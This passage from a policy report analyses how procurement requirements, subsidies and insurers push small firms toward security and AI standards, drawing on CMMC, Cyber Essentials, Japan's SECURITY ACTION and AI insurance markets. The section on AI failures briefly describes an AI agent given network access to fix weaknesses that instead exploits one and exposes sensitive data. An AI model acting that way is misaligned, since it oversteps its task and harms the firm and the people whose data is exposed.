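The department expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors, even for work that did not involve controlled information. The contractors were unsure whether they would need to share such information later, so choosing a certified subcontractor was safer. Some defence offices also began requiring outside assessments in their tenders before Phase II.

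Asking every subcontractor for a certificate, even when a rule doesn't require it, makes sense for a large contractor because the contractor avoids a risk while the subcontractor pays most of the cost. A forecaster who reads only the text of the rule will therefore underestimate how many firms end up having to comply. The same could happen with AI if large suppliers are told to control how AI is used on a contract and find it easiest to ask all their subcontractors for certificates.

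#### The suspension and the review

The department suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a memo in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. She also said the requirements were prohibitively expensive, especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

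Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove outside assessments from open tenders and amend existing contracts. The Phase I self-assessments and the underlying security requirements stayed in force. Large contractors could presumably still prefer certified subcontractors.

A task force was to review the whole CMMC scheme within 60 days. Davies hoped to publish its report and said the result could be anything from an overhaul to small tweaks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that officials would not rule out cancelling the scheme.

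The 60 days ended in September without a settled outcome. On 9 September officials were still reading more than 1,100 responses from industry. Davies said over half of these supported the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported several short- and medium-term steps outlined by the task force. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of that reporting, lists clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security standards and possibly a narrower version of Phase II among the steps. As of 30 October, the department had approved none of them and set no new date.

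The responses also raise doubts about how much the suspension will save small firms. Internal summaries covered 997 of the responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and not knowing which information needed protection, and some about the price of outside assessments. Self-assessment removes only the price of the outside assessment. If the official estimates are comparable, that assessment, at $102,000, is about a sixth of the SBA's highest total, and a firm that has yet to meet the 110 requirements still has to pay the rest.

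Requiring a standard may not make a firm meet it if the firm assesses itself, because it can put off the expensive work and still report a good score. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has already failed, citing its own internal assessments, which were less rigorous than the practice and official assessments that followed. It suggests that IT staff hesitate to report problems that their managers might blame them for. The organisation has an interest in keeping outside assessments, but its explanation is plausible and would apply just as well to a firm scoring its own use of AI.

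The False Claims Act provides one check in American law. It lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and Ramish and Prince warn that the pause may increase contractors' risk of liability under it. The ten violations the inspector general found happened when the Act already applied, so the threat of liability alone was evidently not enough to prevent them.

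### Do suppliers need a requirement, or only an expectation?

In the NCSC's experience, a company that wants to improve its supply chain significantly has to require Cyber Essentials, and promoting the scheme to a small group of suppliers has limited impact. The NCSC itself promotes the certificate and does not publish the figures behind this view, but it has seen more companies try to make such improvements than anyone else has.

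The alternative view is that suppliers will certify once they think customers care. "To give customers confidence" is the most common reason given on Cyber Essentials applications and accounts for most of the recent growth. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, 69% of certificate holders believe the scheme has made them more competitive. Questions from business customers may also help explain why makers of business equipment so often publish a disclosure policy.

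None of this is strong evidence that customers' expectations lead suppliers to adopt a standard without a requirement. Certificate holders who think it helps them win work are most likely to keep it, so the 69% leaves out many who were disappointed. Suppliers may also believe that customers care because they have seen the certificate required in other companies' contracts. If large companies dropped their requirements, suppliers would probably let some of the "voluntary" certificates lapse within a few years.

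The two views are partly about different questions. The NCSC is very likely right about a single company that wants its suppliers certified by a given date. But across the economy, requirements cover so few firms that weaker expectations, which reach many more, could still produce more certificates. Suppose a contract clause covers 2% of small firms and 80% of those certify, while a vague expectation reaches 40% of small firms and leads only 5% of those to certify. The clause would add 1.6 percentage points to uptake, and the expectation would add 2.

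A large company could settle much of this by introducing its requirement in stages. It could divide its suppliers at random, require certificates from one half immediately, and only encourage the other half to get them during the first year. It could then use IASME's tool to compare certification in the two halves, and should also count how many suppliers left.

### What buyers ask about AI

Public buyers have begun to ask about AI, but they mostly ask for information and contractual promises, and seldom for compliance with any of the four AI standards.

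In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. In a second memo, in December 2025, it told agencies to require in contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to ask for documents such as a summary of how the model works and an acceptable use policy. Neither memo made certification to ISO/IEC 42001 a general condition of sale.

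These rules are aimed at firms that sell AI to the government. The April memo largely excludes contractors that use AI while doing other work, though it suggests that agencies consider asking for disclosure. An American accounting firm that uses an AI assistant to audit a federal programme could therefore fall outside most of the requirements, even if its assistant reads the same files as one the agency bought.

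The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local public agencies that the city of San José helped to start, publishes a shared form called the AI FactSheet for suppliers to complete. The form covers the system's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses. A small company that adapts someone else's model will have to get many of the answers from the model's maker. The form could improve what suppliers tell buyers, but a firm can complete it without following any standard, and the buyer has to judge whether the answers are true.

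Australia's model clauses apply more directly to firms that deploy AI. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote them for government buyers to adapt, with separate clauses for suppliers that develop AI systems and suppliers that use AI to provide a service. A consultancy in the second group may have to tell the buyer about its use of AI and remain responsible for the quality of its work. The need for such terms became clear in October 2025, when Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report.

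A British procurement note on AI, first issued in 2024, also gives buyers optional questions on whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether AI forms part of the service. Answering "yes" to both does not disqualify a bidder. DSIT went further in November 2024, when it consulted on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop or use AI. The questionnaire draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, is meant mainly for smaller firms, and produces a score and a list of improvements instead of a certificate. The department said it hoped to build the tool into government procurement. If it did, the tool would be the nearest AI equivalent of the 2014 rule, though a weaker one, because no outside assessor would check the answers.

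Some private buyers ask for more. Microsoft added AI to its supplier requirements in 2024 and expects ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. This fits the earlier evidence from ISO 14001 on distant buyers. But the requirement applies to a fairly narrow group of suppliers. For example, a firm that cleans Microsoft's offices and uses AI to plan its shifts would not normally be supplying an AI system.

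| Request | Reaches firms that sell AI? | Reaches firms that only use it? | Asks for a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memos | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Australian model clauses | Yes | Yes, if they serve government | No |
| British procurement questions | Yes | Yes, if they bid for public work | No |
| Microsoft's supplier rules | Yes | Mostly not | In some cases |

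For most deployers, then, M for an AI standard is close to zero today. The accountancy practice might have to tell a council that it uses an AI assistant, but its other clients are unlikely to ask for an AI certificate.

The cost of complying with a new requirement will probably affect whether it lasts. Britain's rule has lasted 12 years, and the certificate it requires costs a micro firm a few hundred pounds in fees. The US government cancelled its software self-declaration in January 2026 and suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July. The self-declaration was much cheaper than CMMC, so cost is not the whole explanation, and three cases are too few to establish a rule. But a forecast should allow for a substantial chance that any AI requirement will arrive late, in a weaker form, or not at all. The risk is greatest for a requirement that small suppliers undergo a full ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

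## Subsidies: paying firms to certify, and making certification a condition of payment

A government can pay a firm to adopt a standard, or it can require adoption before it subsidises something else, such as new software. Britain and Ireland have paid for security work directly and reached small numbers of organisations. Japan made a free self-declaration a condition of its IT subsidies, and organisations filed 400,000 declarations in eight years, but most of those declarations are weak evidence that security improved.

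### Paying for the work

In early 2023 the NCSC launched the Funded Cyber Essentials Programme, which gives small organisations in chosen sectors free help to reach Cyber Essentials Plus. Each organisation gets around 20 hours with an adviser, who helps it put the five controls in place, and then has a technical check (IASME, *Helping vulnerable orgs ‘slam the door shut’ on most common cyber attacks*, 2024). If an organisation can't reach the Plus level, the adviser does as much as possible and leaves a list of what remains.

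The programme approved 369 applications in its first round, 78% from charities and 22% from legal aid firms. That equals about 0.03% of Britain's 1.37 million micro and small firms, and some approved applicants may never have been certified. Later rounds covered domestic abuse charities, small AI developers (from February 2024) and barristers.

IASME's account gives no budget or cost per organisation, so these figures are a rough estimate. At an assumed £100 an hour, the advice would cost £2,000. A Plus certificate for a micro firm starts at about £1,400, bringing the total to about £3,400. If the government spent all of the £90 million it announced for cyber resilience in 2026 this way, it could help about 26,500 organisations once, or 1.9% of micro and small firms. It might run out of advisers first. IASME counted 94 of them a year after the adviser scheme opened in April 2023. If each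 helped 80 firms a year, together they could help about 7,500 a year.

Ireland spent far more on each firm. A company first had an expert review its security, at a price of €3,000, of which the state paid 80%. It could then apply for a grant covering 80% of the cost of fixing what the expert had found. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC NCC-IE Cyber Security Improvement Grant* (2026) gives the results of three rounds in 2024 and 2025:

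| Round | Applications | Grants | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 23 | 2 | €61,645 |
| January 2025 | 52 | 31 | €1,085,229 |
| June 2025 | 41 | 17 | €596,640 |
| All | 116 | 50 | €1,743,513 |

The average grant was €34,870, so the average firm added about €8,700 of its own. The official maximum was €60,000, yet no grant reached €40,000, and 17 of the 50 fell between €39,000 and €40,000. Applicants seem to have sized their projects to a limit of about €40,000, so the average is a poor guide to what the work needed to cost. The budget wasn't the only constraint on the number of grants, because 66 applications failed while about €256,000 of the €2 million went unspent.

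The grant probably improved security at most of the 50 firms, since they bought things like backups and staff training. NCSC Ireland concludes that it improved security at all 50, but the evaluation does not describe any security tests before and after the work. The grant also did not require a certificate that an outsider could count.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has also offered to pay up to 70% of the cost of consultants who prepare small firms for its Cyber Essentials mark, which is separate from the British one. In 2019 Canada launched CyberSecure Canada, a certificate designed for smaller organisations.

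### When the funding ends

The British programme pays for each organisation's certification only once. The rules for barristers in the NI Cyber Security Centre's *National Funded Cyber Essentials Programme 2024* exclude anyone who has taken part before. The certificate expires after a year, and each funded organisation then has to decide whether to pay for renewal itself.

Whether the firm renews depends on whether the grant removed a one-off cost or a yearly one. A one-off grant leads to lasting adoption only if the certificate's yearly benefit to the firm is greater than the yearly cost of keeping it once the equipment and settings are in place, however much the state paid in the first year. The accountancy practice in the earlier example gains £1,200 a year from the standard. It would renew if keeping the certificate cost £1,000 a year and drop out if it cost £2,000. A micro firm could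 also step down from the Plus level to the much cheaper basic certificate.

Neither of IASME's accounts of the programme gives a renewal rate, and the Irish evaluation ends with the awards. The nearest figure is the earlier estimate that about 23% of first-time Cyber Essentials holders leave at their first renewal. The share would probably be higher among funded organisations, since some joined only because the programme was free. IASME could find out by checking how many funded organisations still appear in its register, at either level.

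### Japan: no declaration, no subsidy

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) opened a scheme called SECURITY ACTION in April 2017. IPA's *Information security awareness promotion initiatives for SMEs* describes its two levels, both of which are free and self-declared. For one star, a firm declares that it is committed to five measures: updating software, running antivirus software, strengthening passwords, reviewing file-sharing settings and keeping up with new threats. It need not have taken any of them yet. For two stars, it completes a 25-question self-assessment and publishes a security policy.

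From April 2018, firms had to make a declaration before applying for the national IT subsidy, which helps them buy software. IPA, in *SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言数が 10 万件を突破！* (2020), attributed the growth in declarations that followed to this rule and a similar one in Tokyo. The later milestones come from IPA's *SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言数が40万件を突破！* (2025).

| Date | Declarations | Average per month since previous row | Share of 3.36 million firms |
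|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 60,000 | 2,500 (since April 2017) | 1.8% |
| July 2020 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 3.0% |
| June 2022 | 200,000 | 4,300 | 6.0% |
| October 2023 | 300,000 | 6,300 | 8.9% |
| April 2025 | 400,000 | 5,600 | 11.9% |

(The last column uses the number of small and medium-sized enterprises in Japan's 2021 economic census, which includes sole traders.)

When Cyber Essentials was about as old as the Japanese scheme, it covered about 1.7% of British firms with employees. The gap is very large, though the comparison somewhat overstates it. Japan's total appears to include every declaration since 2017, while the British figure counts one year's certificates. Some Japanese declarers are also medical corporations and other bodies that the census figure doesn't include.

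The dates alone do not prove that subsidies caused it, because IPA began taking applications online in the same month as the subsidy rule. The pace did pick up after two more national subsidies added the requirement in February and May 2022, according to IPA's *SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言数が20万件を突破！* (2022). Firms' own answers are better evidence. In early 2024 the agency surveyed organisations that had made a declaration and received 5,577 replies, which it reported in IPA's *2023年度宣言事業者における情報セキュリティ対策の実態調査* (2024). Respondents could give several reasons:

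| Reason for declaring | All | One star | Two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidy required it | 75.1% | 83.4% | 54.7% |
| To improve their own security | 24.4% | 21.9% | 42.9% |
| To win business or customers' trust | 16.6% | 13.0% | 37.9% |
| A customer had declared or recommended it | 4.9% | 4.1% | 8.7% |

Recent declarers were also more likely to give subsidies as a reason (81%) than firms that declared before 2020 (67%). If three-quarters of the 400,000 firms declared because of a subsidy, the requirement led about 9% of Japan's smaller firms to declare. By comparison, Britain's rule for government suppliers accounts for uptake of around 1%, and only 0.4% of Cyber Essentials applicants say a grant requires the certificate.

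### What the declarations are worth

Many of the firms seem to have forgotten about their declaration after applying for the money. In the 2024 survey, 22.7% did not know whether they had one star or two, and 79.6% did not use the scheme's logo anywhere, so their customers had little chance to see the declaration and trust them more for it. When IPA asked in 2018, 46% expected their standing with customers to improve; in 2024, 13% said it had.

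Of the respondents, 40% named at least one benefit, most often greater awareness of security among managers or staff. Another 34% saw no benefit and 26% did not know. These results probably overrepresent the more engaged firms, since there were fewer than two replies for every 100 declarations. One respondent said its firm would never have declared without the subsidy. Another had declared mainly for the money, but reported that the firm's security improved in the process.

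A separate survey suggests that firms often forget their declarations. In late 2024 IPA surveyed 4,191 smaller firms from a web panel, whether or not they had declared anything. *2024年度 中小企業における情報セキュリティ対策に関する実態調査報告書* (2025) reports that 3.8% said they had one star and 2.0% said they had two. At most 5.8% therefore claimed a star, while the count of declarations implied about 11%. Part of the gap could come from firms that have closed or from respondents who didn't know what a colleague had filed. In British surveys, by contrast, more small firms claimed Cyber Essentials than held it. A survey and a register can differ by a factor of two in either direction.

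Evidence on whether declarers carry out the measures is mixed, and the more favorable evidence covers only two-star firms. The Japan Network Security Association (JNSA), an industry body, emailed 33,573 of them in late 2024 and got 1,867 replies. The table compares the results, from JNSA's *SECURITY ACTION 宣言事業者（二つ星）における情報セキュリティ自社診断の実態調査* (2025), with those from the web panel, which answered the same questions at about the same time.

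| Measure | Two-star firms, fully in place | Two-star firms, at least partly | All smaller firms, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software kept up to date | 78% | 99% | 73% |
| Antivirus software | 87% | 98% | 71% |
| Sharing news of threats with staff | 48% | 84% | 38% |
| A plan for security incidents | 47% | 77% | 40% |
| Written security rules for staff | 46% | 79% | 39% |

Two-star firms report doing much more than other firms, but the declaration may not be the reason. Only 6% of the firms contacted replied, and nobody checked their answers. Information and communications firms, which do better on nearly every item, made up 16% of respondents but 8% of the web panel. Two-star firms were about twice as likely as one-star firms to have declared because they wanted better security. Fewer than half of the two-star firms had written rules fully in place, even though they had completed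 the self-assessment.

There is much less evidence about one-star firms, which make up most declarers. The 2024 survey of declarers did not cover which of the five measures they had in place. It covered what they had done in the past year or planned for the next, and only 21% of all declarers mentioned checking the five measures. In the web panel, about 30% of firms carried out all five at least partly. A one-star declaration may therefore come from a firm no more careful than average.

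### Why cheap declarations spread so easily

Suppose the accountancy practice wants a £2,000 grant for new software, and the only condition is a declaration that takes an hour. The practice would make the declaration whether or not it planned to act on it, and would do best financially by doing nothing more. The same is true when a client asks only to see a certificate. The result is symbolic adoption, although a firm making a one-star promise can do this without lying.

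The same reasoning shows why the declaration carries so little information. If 30 of every 100 applicants have the measures in place, and all 100 declare because declaring is nearly free, then 30% of declarers have the measures, and a declaration reveals nothing new about a firm's security. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that buyers can learn from a signal when it costs good sellers less than bad ones. A checked certificate would meet that condition, because a careful firm would pay only for the assessment, while a careless one would also have to put the measures in place. If all 30 careful firms still applied and only 35 of the 70 careless ones did, 30 of the 65 certificate holders, or 46%, would have been careful to begin with. If the assessment was reliable, the 35 careless holders would also have had to put the measures in place.

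But the stricter condition deters firms. The practice would not find it worthwhile to apply for £2,000 if the grant required the £4,000 certificate. Governments usually offer such subsidies to get small firms to buy software, so officials have a reason to keep the condition easy to meet. In one scheme, an applicant could prove it had made its declaration by attaching the automatic email from IPA's system, according to *事業者による SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言申し込みの確認方法について* (2023), a note on acceptable proof.

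Random checks are a possible compromise, though they would have to be frequent. Skipping the practices saves the accountancy firm £3,200 a year but adds £1,200 in expected losses, a net gain of £2,000. If a firm that fails a check has to repay a £5,000 grant, the chance of a check must exceed 40% to make skipping unprofitable. Adding a fine equal to the grant would lower the threshold to 20%.

| | British programme | Irish grant | Japanese declaration |
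|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 369 approved applications in the first round | 50 firms | 400,000 declarations in eight years |
| Public cost for each | About £3,400 (rough estimate) | €34,870, plus €2,400 for the review | Probably very little beyond the subsidy itself |
| What the money requires | Work towards five controls | Fixing problems an expert found | For one star, a promise |
| Outside check on security | Yes, a technical test | Yes, before the work | No |

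The declaration could still be better value for a government, even if it changes few firms. Suppose it costs £5 to process and leads one firm in 50 to improve its security, so that each improvement costs the state £250. If the British programme costs £3,400 per organisation and leads 80% of them to improve, each improvement costs £4,250. Both percentages are guesses, and 20 hours with an adviser should achieve much more than a declaration. A trial could replace the guesses with data by randomly choosing which subsidy applicants must declare, then inspecting a sample of both groups a year later.

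Subsidies also appeal to firms that feel little pressure from customers. In the web panel, about 12% of firms had received a security request from a customer. When IPA asked the same firms what results would persuade them to do more, 21% chose winning subsidies, 13% gaining existing customers' trust and 8% getting new business. The smallest firms, which procurement rules seldom reach, chose subsidies most often, at about 25%, compared with about 14% of firms with more than 100 employees.

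### Money for AI, but not yet for AI standards

Japan has renamed its IT subsidy the Digitalization/AI Introduction Subsidy. *Digitalization/AI Introduction Subsidy Application*, a page by Support Administrative Scrivener Corporation, a firm that prepares applications, lists 2026 categories for business software, invoicing, security and joint projects between companies, but none for adopting an AI standard. IPA's description of SECURITY ACTION, last updated in August 2025, still made the declaration a condition of the subsidy under its old name. If that rule carries over, a firm could get public money for an AI assistant after promising to strengthen its passwords, without promising anything about how it will use the assistant. Some firms told JNSA in interviews that their worries included security measures and rules for using AI, which the 25 questions leave out.

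Britain's funding for AI firms has a similar limit. The round that opened in February 2024 was for small companies developing fundamental AI technologies, so the accountancy practice would not have qualified. Companies that qualified received help with Cyber Essentials Plus, which checks ordinary security controls but not how a firm tests or supervises a model.

Adding an AI declaration to Japan's subsidy would be cheap and quick because the application process already exists. Based on SECURITY ACTION's record, such a rule could bring in tens of thousands of declarations within two years. A forecast of self-declared adoption should therefore allow for a sudden jump if a large subsidy adds the condition. A forecast of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates should change much less, because a firm that can get the subsidy with a free declaration does not need to pay an auditor.

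## Insurance: whether insurers make firms adopt standards

Insurers pay when a firm's security fails, so they have a reason to want firms to meet a standard. But they have pushed firms towards a few controls, most clearly multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code on a phone), and have rarely insisted on a certificate. They have barely started doing this for AI, partly because they have few claims to learn from.

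### Four ways to influence a firm

An insurer can refuse to cover firms that lack a control or certificate, or charge careful firms less. It can ask about security on the proposal form, which firms complete when they apply. It can also bundle cover with a certificate for one fee.

Refusing to insure a firm is most likely to make it adopt standards if it cannot do without insurance. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's research body, notes that some companies buy cyber cover only because a customer's contract requires it. These firms could lose the contract if an insurer refused them, so much of the insurer's power over them comes from the customer's requirement. Other firms can switch to a less demanding insurer or go without cover, as about half of British businesses do. An insurer that refuses applicants its competitors would accept therefore mostly loses customers.

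Insurers need loss data to know how much a standard reduces claims before they can safely offer a discount, and the discounts are limited in size. According to the Geneva Association, insurance pays close to 70% of the average cost of an incident at smaller firms in the United States, Canada and Britain. In the earlier example, the standard cut the accountancy practice's yearly chance of a £60,000 loss from 5% to 3%, which saves an average of £1,200 a year. If an insurer paid 70% of that loss, it would save £840 of this and the practice would save £360. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the practice would gain only £1,200 a year, which is not enough to make a £4,000 standard worthwhile.

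If the practice is legally liable for its clients' losses and the policy covers them, adding the clients' £150,000 raises the yearly saving to £4,200, which is just enough to change the result. Insurance can therefore do most to encourage adoption where the law makes firms pay for the harm they cause to others.

Insurers can ask firms about their safeguards at little cost, but they depend on firms to answer truthfully. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had greatly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer honestly, but an insurer may discover a false answer only after an attack.

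Bundling needs neither detailed pricing nor a long questionnaire. It does require firms to want the insurance enough to get the certificate for it.

### What insurers have done for Cyber Essentials

In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, 47% of British businesses said they had some form of insurance against cyber risks, which can mean cover within a general business policy. That is roughly 670,000 businesses. The share was 55% for small firms and 61% for medium ones. But by CyberSmart's count, only 894 Cyber Essentials applications (about 2%) in the year to June 2026 listed an insurer's requirement as the reason. That is about one for every 750 insured businesses.

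This probably undercounts insurers' influence. The 2025 application form, as reproduced by Bulletproof, a security company, asks for a primary and a secondary reason. The published figures include only one reason per certificate, so they presumably leave out firms for which the insurer was the secondary reason. Even if the true number were five times as high, it would be only one application for every 150 insured businesses.

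The insurance policy bundled with Cyber Essentials has done even less to attract firms. A British organisation with turnover under £20 million can get it at no extra charge if it certifies all of its operations. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* lists a £25,000 limit and AIG as the insurer. In the 2024 evaluation of Cyber Essentials, 55% of current and lapsed holders said they had taken the policy, and they rated its value at 6.6 out of 10. But only about 1% of micro organisations, and almost no larger ones, had first certified mainly to get it.

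The low limit may be part of the reason, since some holders told the evaluators that £25,000 would not cover a serious attack. Others already had a bigger policy. Most firms also expect little or no loss. Among businesses in the DSIT survey that had had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. These are firms' own estimates and probably miss some costs, but they help explain why free insurance does not persuade owners to certify.

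### What happened when ransomware losses rose

Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, divide the history of cyber insurance into three phases: experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. In the ransomware phase, criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, and insurers' losses rose sharply. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to late 2021. Insurers also reduced coverage and asked harder questions about sign-in, backups and remote access.

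Most insurers were tightening their terms at the same time in those years, so firms had fewer alternatives. The Geneva Association gives undated examples of insurers refusing cover. Allianz turned away an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other failings, and a financial firm with weak protection for its devices and network.

Surveys suggest that such demands affected many more firms. In 2024, 96% of companies surveyed by Delinea had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and 76% of those surveyed by Sophos had invested in security in order to apply. Delinea and Sophos both sell security products, and their figures do not show how many firms would have made these purchases anyway, or whether the purchases brought firms closer to meeting a full standard.

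Insurers seem to have acted mainly by asking firms questions and limiting cover. Dingchen Ning of the University of St Gallen, whose work the Geneva Association summarises, studied data from a large American broker. The analysis of who obtained cover used data from 2021 and 2022, when prices were high. Firms that rated their own security better were more likely to get insurance, but scores from outside security scans made no clear difference. Those scores also had no meaningful effect on small firms' premiums. Insurers managed their exposure mostly by capping cover, especially for large firms.

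A careful small firm therefore saved little on its premium even when insurers were most worried. Ning also found no sign that firms became riskier once insured, so insurance may not weaken their incentives as much as the £360 calculation implies.

Prices peaked in 2022 and then fell as insurers competed for customers again. Firms do not seem to have dropped the controls. In the DSIT survey, the share of micro businesses that require two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in the latest year, well after the peak. Insurers may have contributed to this, but software suppliers were also making two-factor authentication a default setting or a requirement. A firm saves almost nothing by removing it once it is set up, whereas a certificate has to be bought again every year. A brief period of pressure from insurers could therefore have a longer effect on controls than on certificates.

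Some of the evidence on prices conflicts. IT Brief UK's *UK cyber insurance premiums soar as identity controls tighten* (2025) reports a Delinea study in which 70% of British organisations said their insurance costs had risen over the past year, often because of stricter requirements. Firms can pay more while prices fall if they buy more cover. Delinea sells the kind of sign-in controls that, according to its study, insurers want.

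### Insurers as regulators

Researchers disagree about how far insurers' requirements amount to regulation. In *Mapping the Coverage of Security Controls in Cyber Insurance Proposal Forms* (2017), Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 British and American forms with two recognised lists of security controls, one of them the list behind ISO/IEC 27001. The forms matched neither list well, so a firm could satisfy its insurer and still be far from meeting the standard.

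Shauhin Talesh, a law professor, concluded in *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance* (2018) that insurers act as "compliance managers", offering training, legal help and security advice along with the policy. He drew on interviews, conferences and insurers' own materials. Josephine Wolff, however, argues in her book *Cyberinsurance Policy* (reviewed by Talesh in *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2022) that insurers have done little to improve security, partly because they lacked the data to know which measures reduce losses.

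The disagreement comes partly from looking at what insurers offer instead of what their customers do. In one survey cited by the Geneva Association, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk-management services in their policy. Talesh could be right that insurers provide a lot of compliance help, and Wolff could also be right that this help has changed security less than people hoped.

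When insurers demand only a few measures, firms can also stop once they have met those demands. NCSC's *Cyber insurance guidance* warns firms not to do only what an insurer requires, since that may not protect what matters most to them. The difference between practice and certification matters for forecasting because insurers have probably brought many firms' practices slightly closer to a standard without leading many firms to get certified.

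### Do certified firms make 92% fewer claims?

In October 2024 Britain's cyber security minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and concluded that the scheme was working, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The figure appears widely in publicity for the scheme. If the certificate caused the whole difference, insurers would have a strong reason to require it.

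*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free bundled insurance. The post does not give the number of firms or claims behind it. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80%, and compared certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. If the 92% uses the same comparison, the certified group's claim rate fell from 20% to 8% of the uncertified group's rate within about two years. Better security could have caused some of that fall, but so could a small number of claims or a change in which organisations were in each group.

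The two groups probably differ in more than their security. Certified firms got the policy as a free extra, while the others presumably chose to buy it. Ning's American data suggest that riskier firms are more likely to buy cyber insurance. A firm that paid for a policy is also more likely to remember it after an attack, and a certified firm that also has a larger policy may claim on that one instead.

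Certified firms may also have been more careful to begin with, as their answers to Pye Tait Consulting suggested. But some differences between certified and uncertified firms would make the certificate look less effective than it is. Holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never certified, and some may be worried because they are bigger targets. Almost two-thirds of holders said certification helps them recognise a common attack, which could lead them to claim more often.

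A simple calculation shows how much depends on these differences. Let s be the certified firms' incident rate if they had lacked the controls, relative to the comparison group's rate. Let c be their relative chance of claiming after an incident, and e the share of incidents that still happen once the controls are in place. A 92% reduction in claims means that

s × c × e = 0.08.

| Certified firms' incident rate without the controls (s) | Their chance of claiming after an incident (c) | Reduction in incidents due to the controls (1 − e) |
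|---|---|---|
| Same as others | Same as others | 92% |
| Half | Same as others | 84% |
| Half | Half | 68% |
| A third | A quarter | 4% |

The last row requires very large differences between the groups, so selection probably does not explain everything. Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 technical study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. But that study tested the controls, and a certificate prevents attacks only if the firm would otherwise have lacked some of them. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* attributes the 92% to organisations with the "controls in place", although the comparison was between firms with and without a certificate.

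The insurer could get a better estimate by following the same firms before and after they certify, if it covers them in both periods. A trial that offered free certification to randomly chosen policyholders would be better still.

Even if the 92% reduction were real, it would only cut the accountancy practice's yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 0.4%. That would save the practice £2,760 a year, less than the £4,000 cost. Insurers' behaviour has also changed little since the minister's speech, judging by the share of applications that name an insurer's requirement, which has hardly moved.

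### Who pays when AI fails

An AI failure does not always look like a cyber attack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that gives an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) access to its network to fix weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data, with no outside hacker involved.

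Losses from wrong advice are even less like those that ordinary cyber insurance covers. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that a costly decision by a system working as designed may look more like a professional-liability loss. If the accountancy practice's AI assistant gives a client bad tax advice, the practice's professional indemnity insurer may matter much more than its cyber insurer.

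Until recently, many policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* says insurers added AI exclusions and revised wording in cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies ahead of 2026 renewals. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A firm with several policies could now find that none fully covers an AI failure.

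Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. Claims Journal reported that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said that ordinary cyber incidents remain covered when AI contributes to them. Some executives were still discussing narrower exclusions, including one for losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once.

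When an insurer excludes AI failures from a policy, the deployer bears more of any loss itself, so it has more reason to take precautions. But the insurer no longer has any reason to ask how the deployer uses AI. An exclusion would encourage certification much more directly if the insurer agreed to remove it for certified firms.

Firms can also buy separate AI policies. Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla and Embroker offer cover of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. PYMNTS compares this with the early cyber insurance market, where insurers removed cyber losses from general policies and then sold cover for them separately. If AI follows the same path, the AI insurance market could grow for years without many firms getting certified.

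### AIUC-1: a standard written by an insurance company

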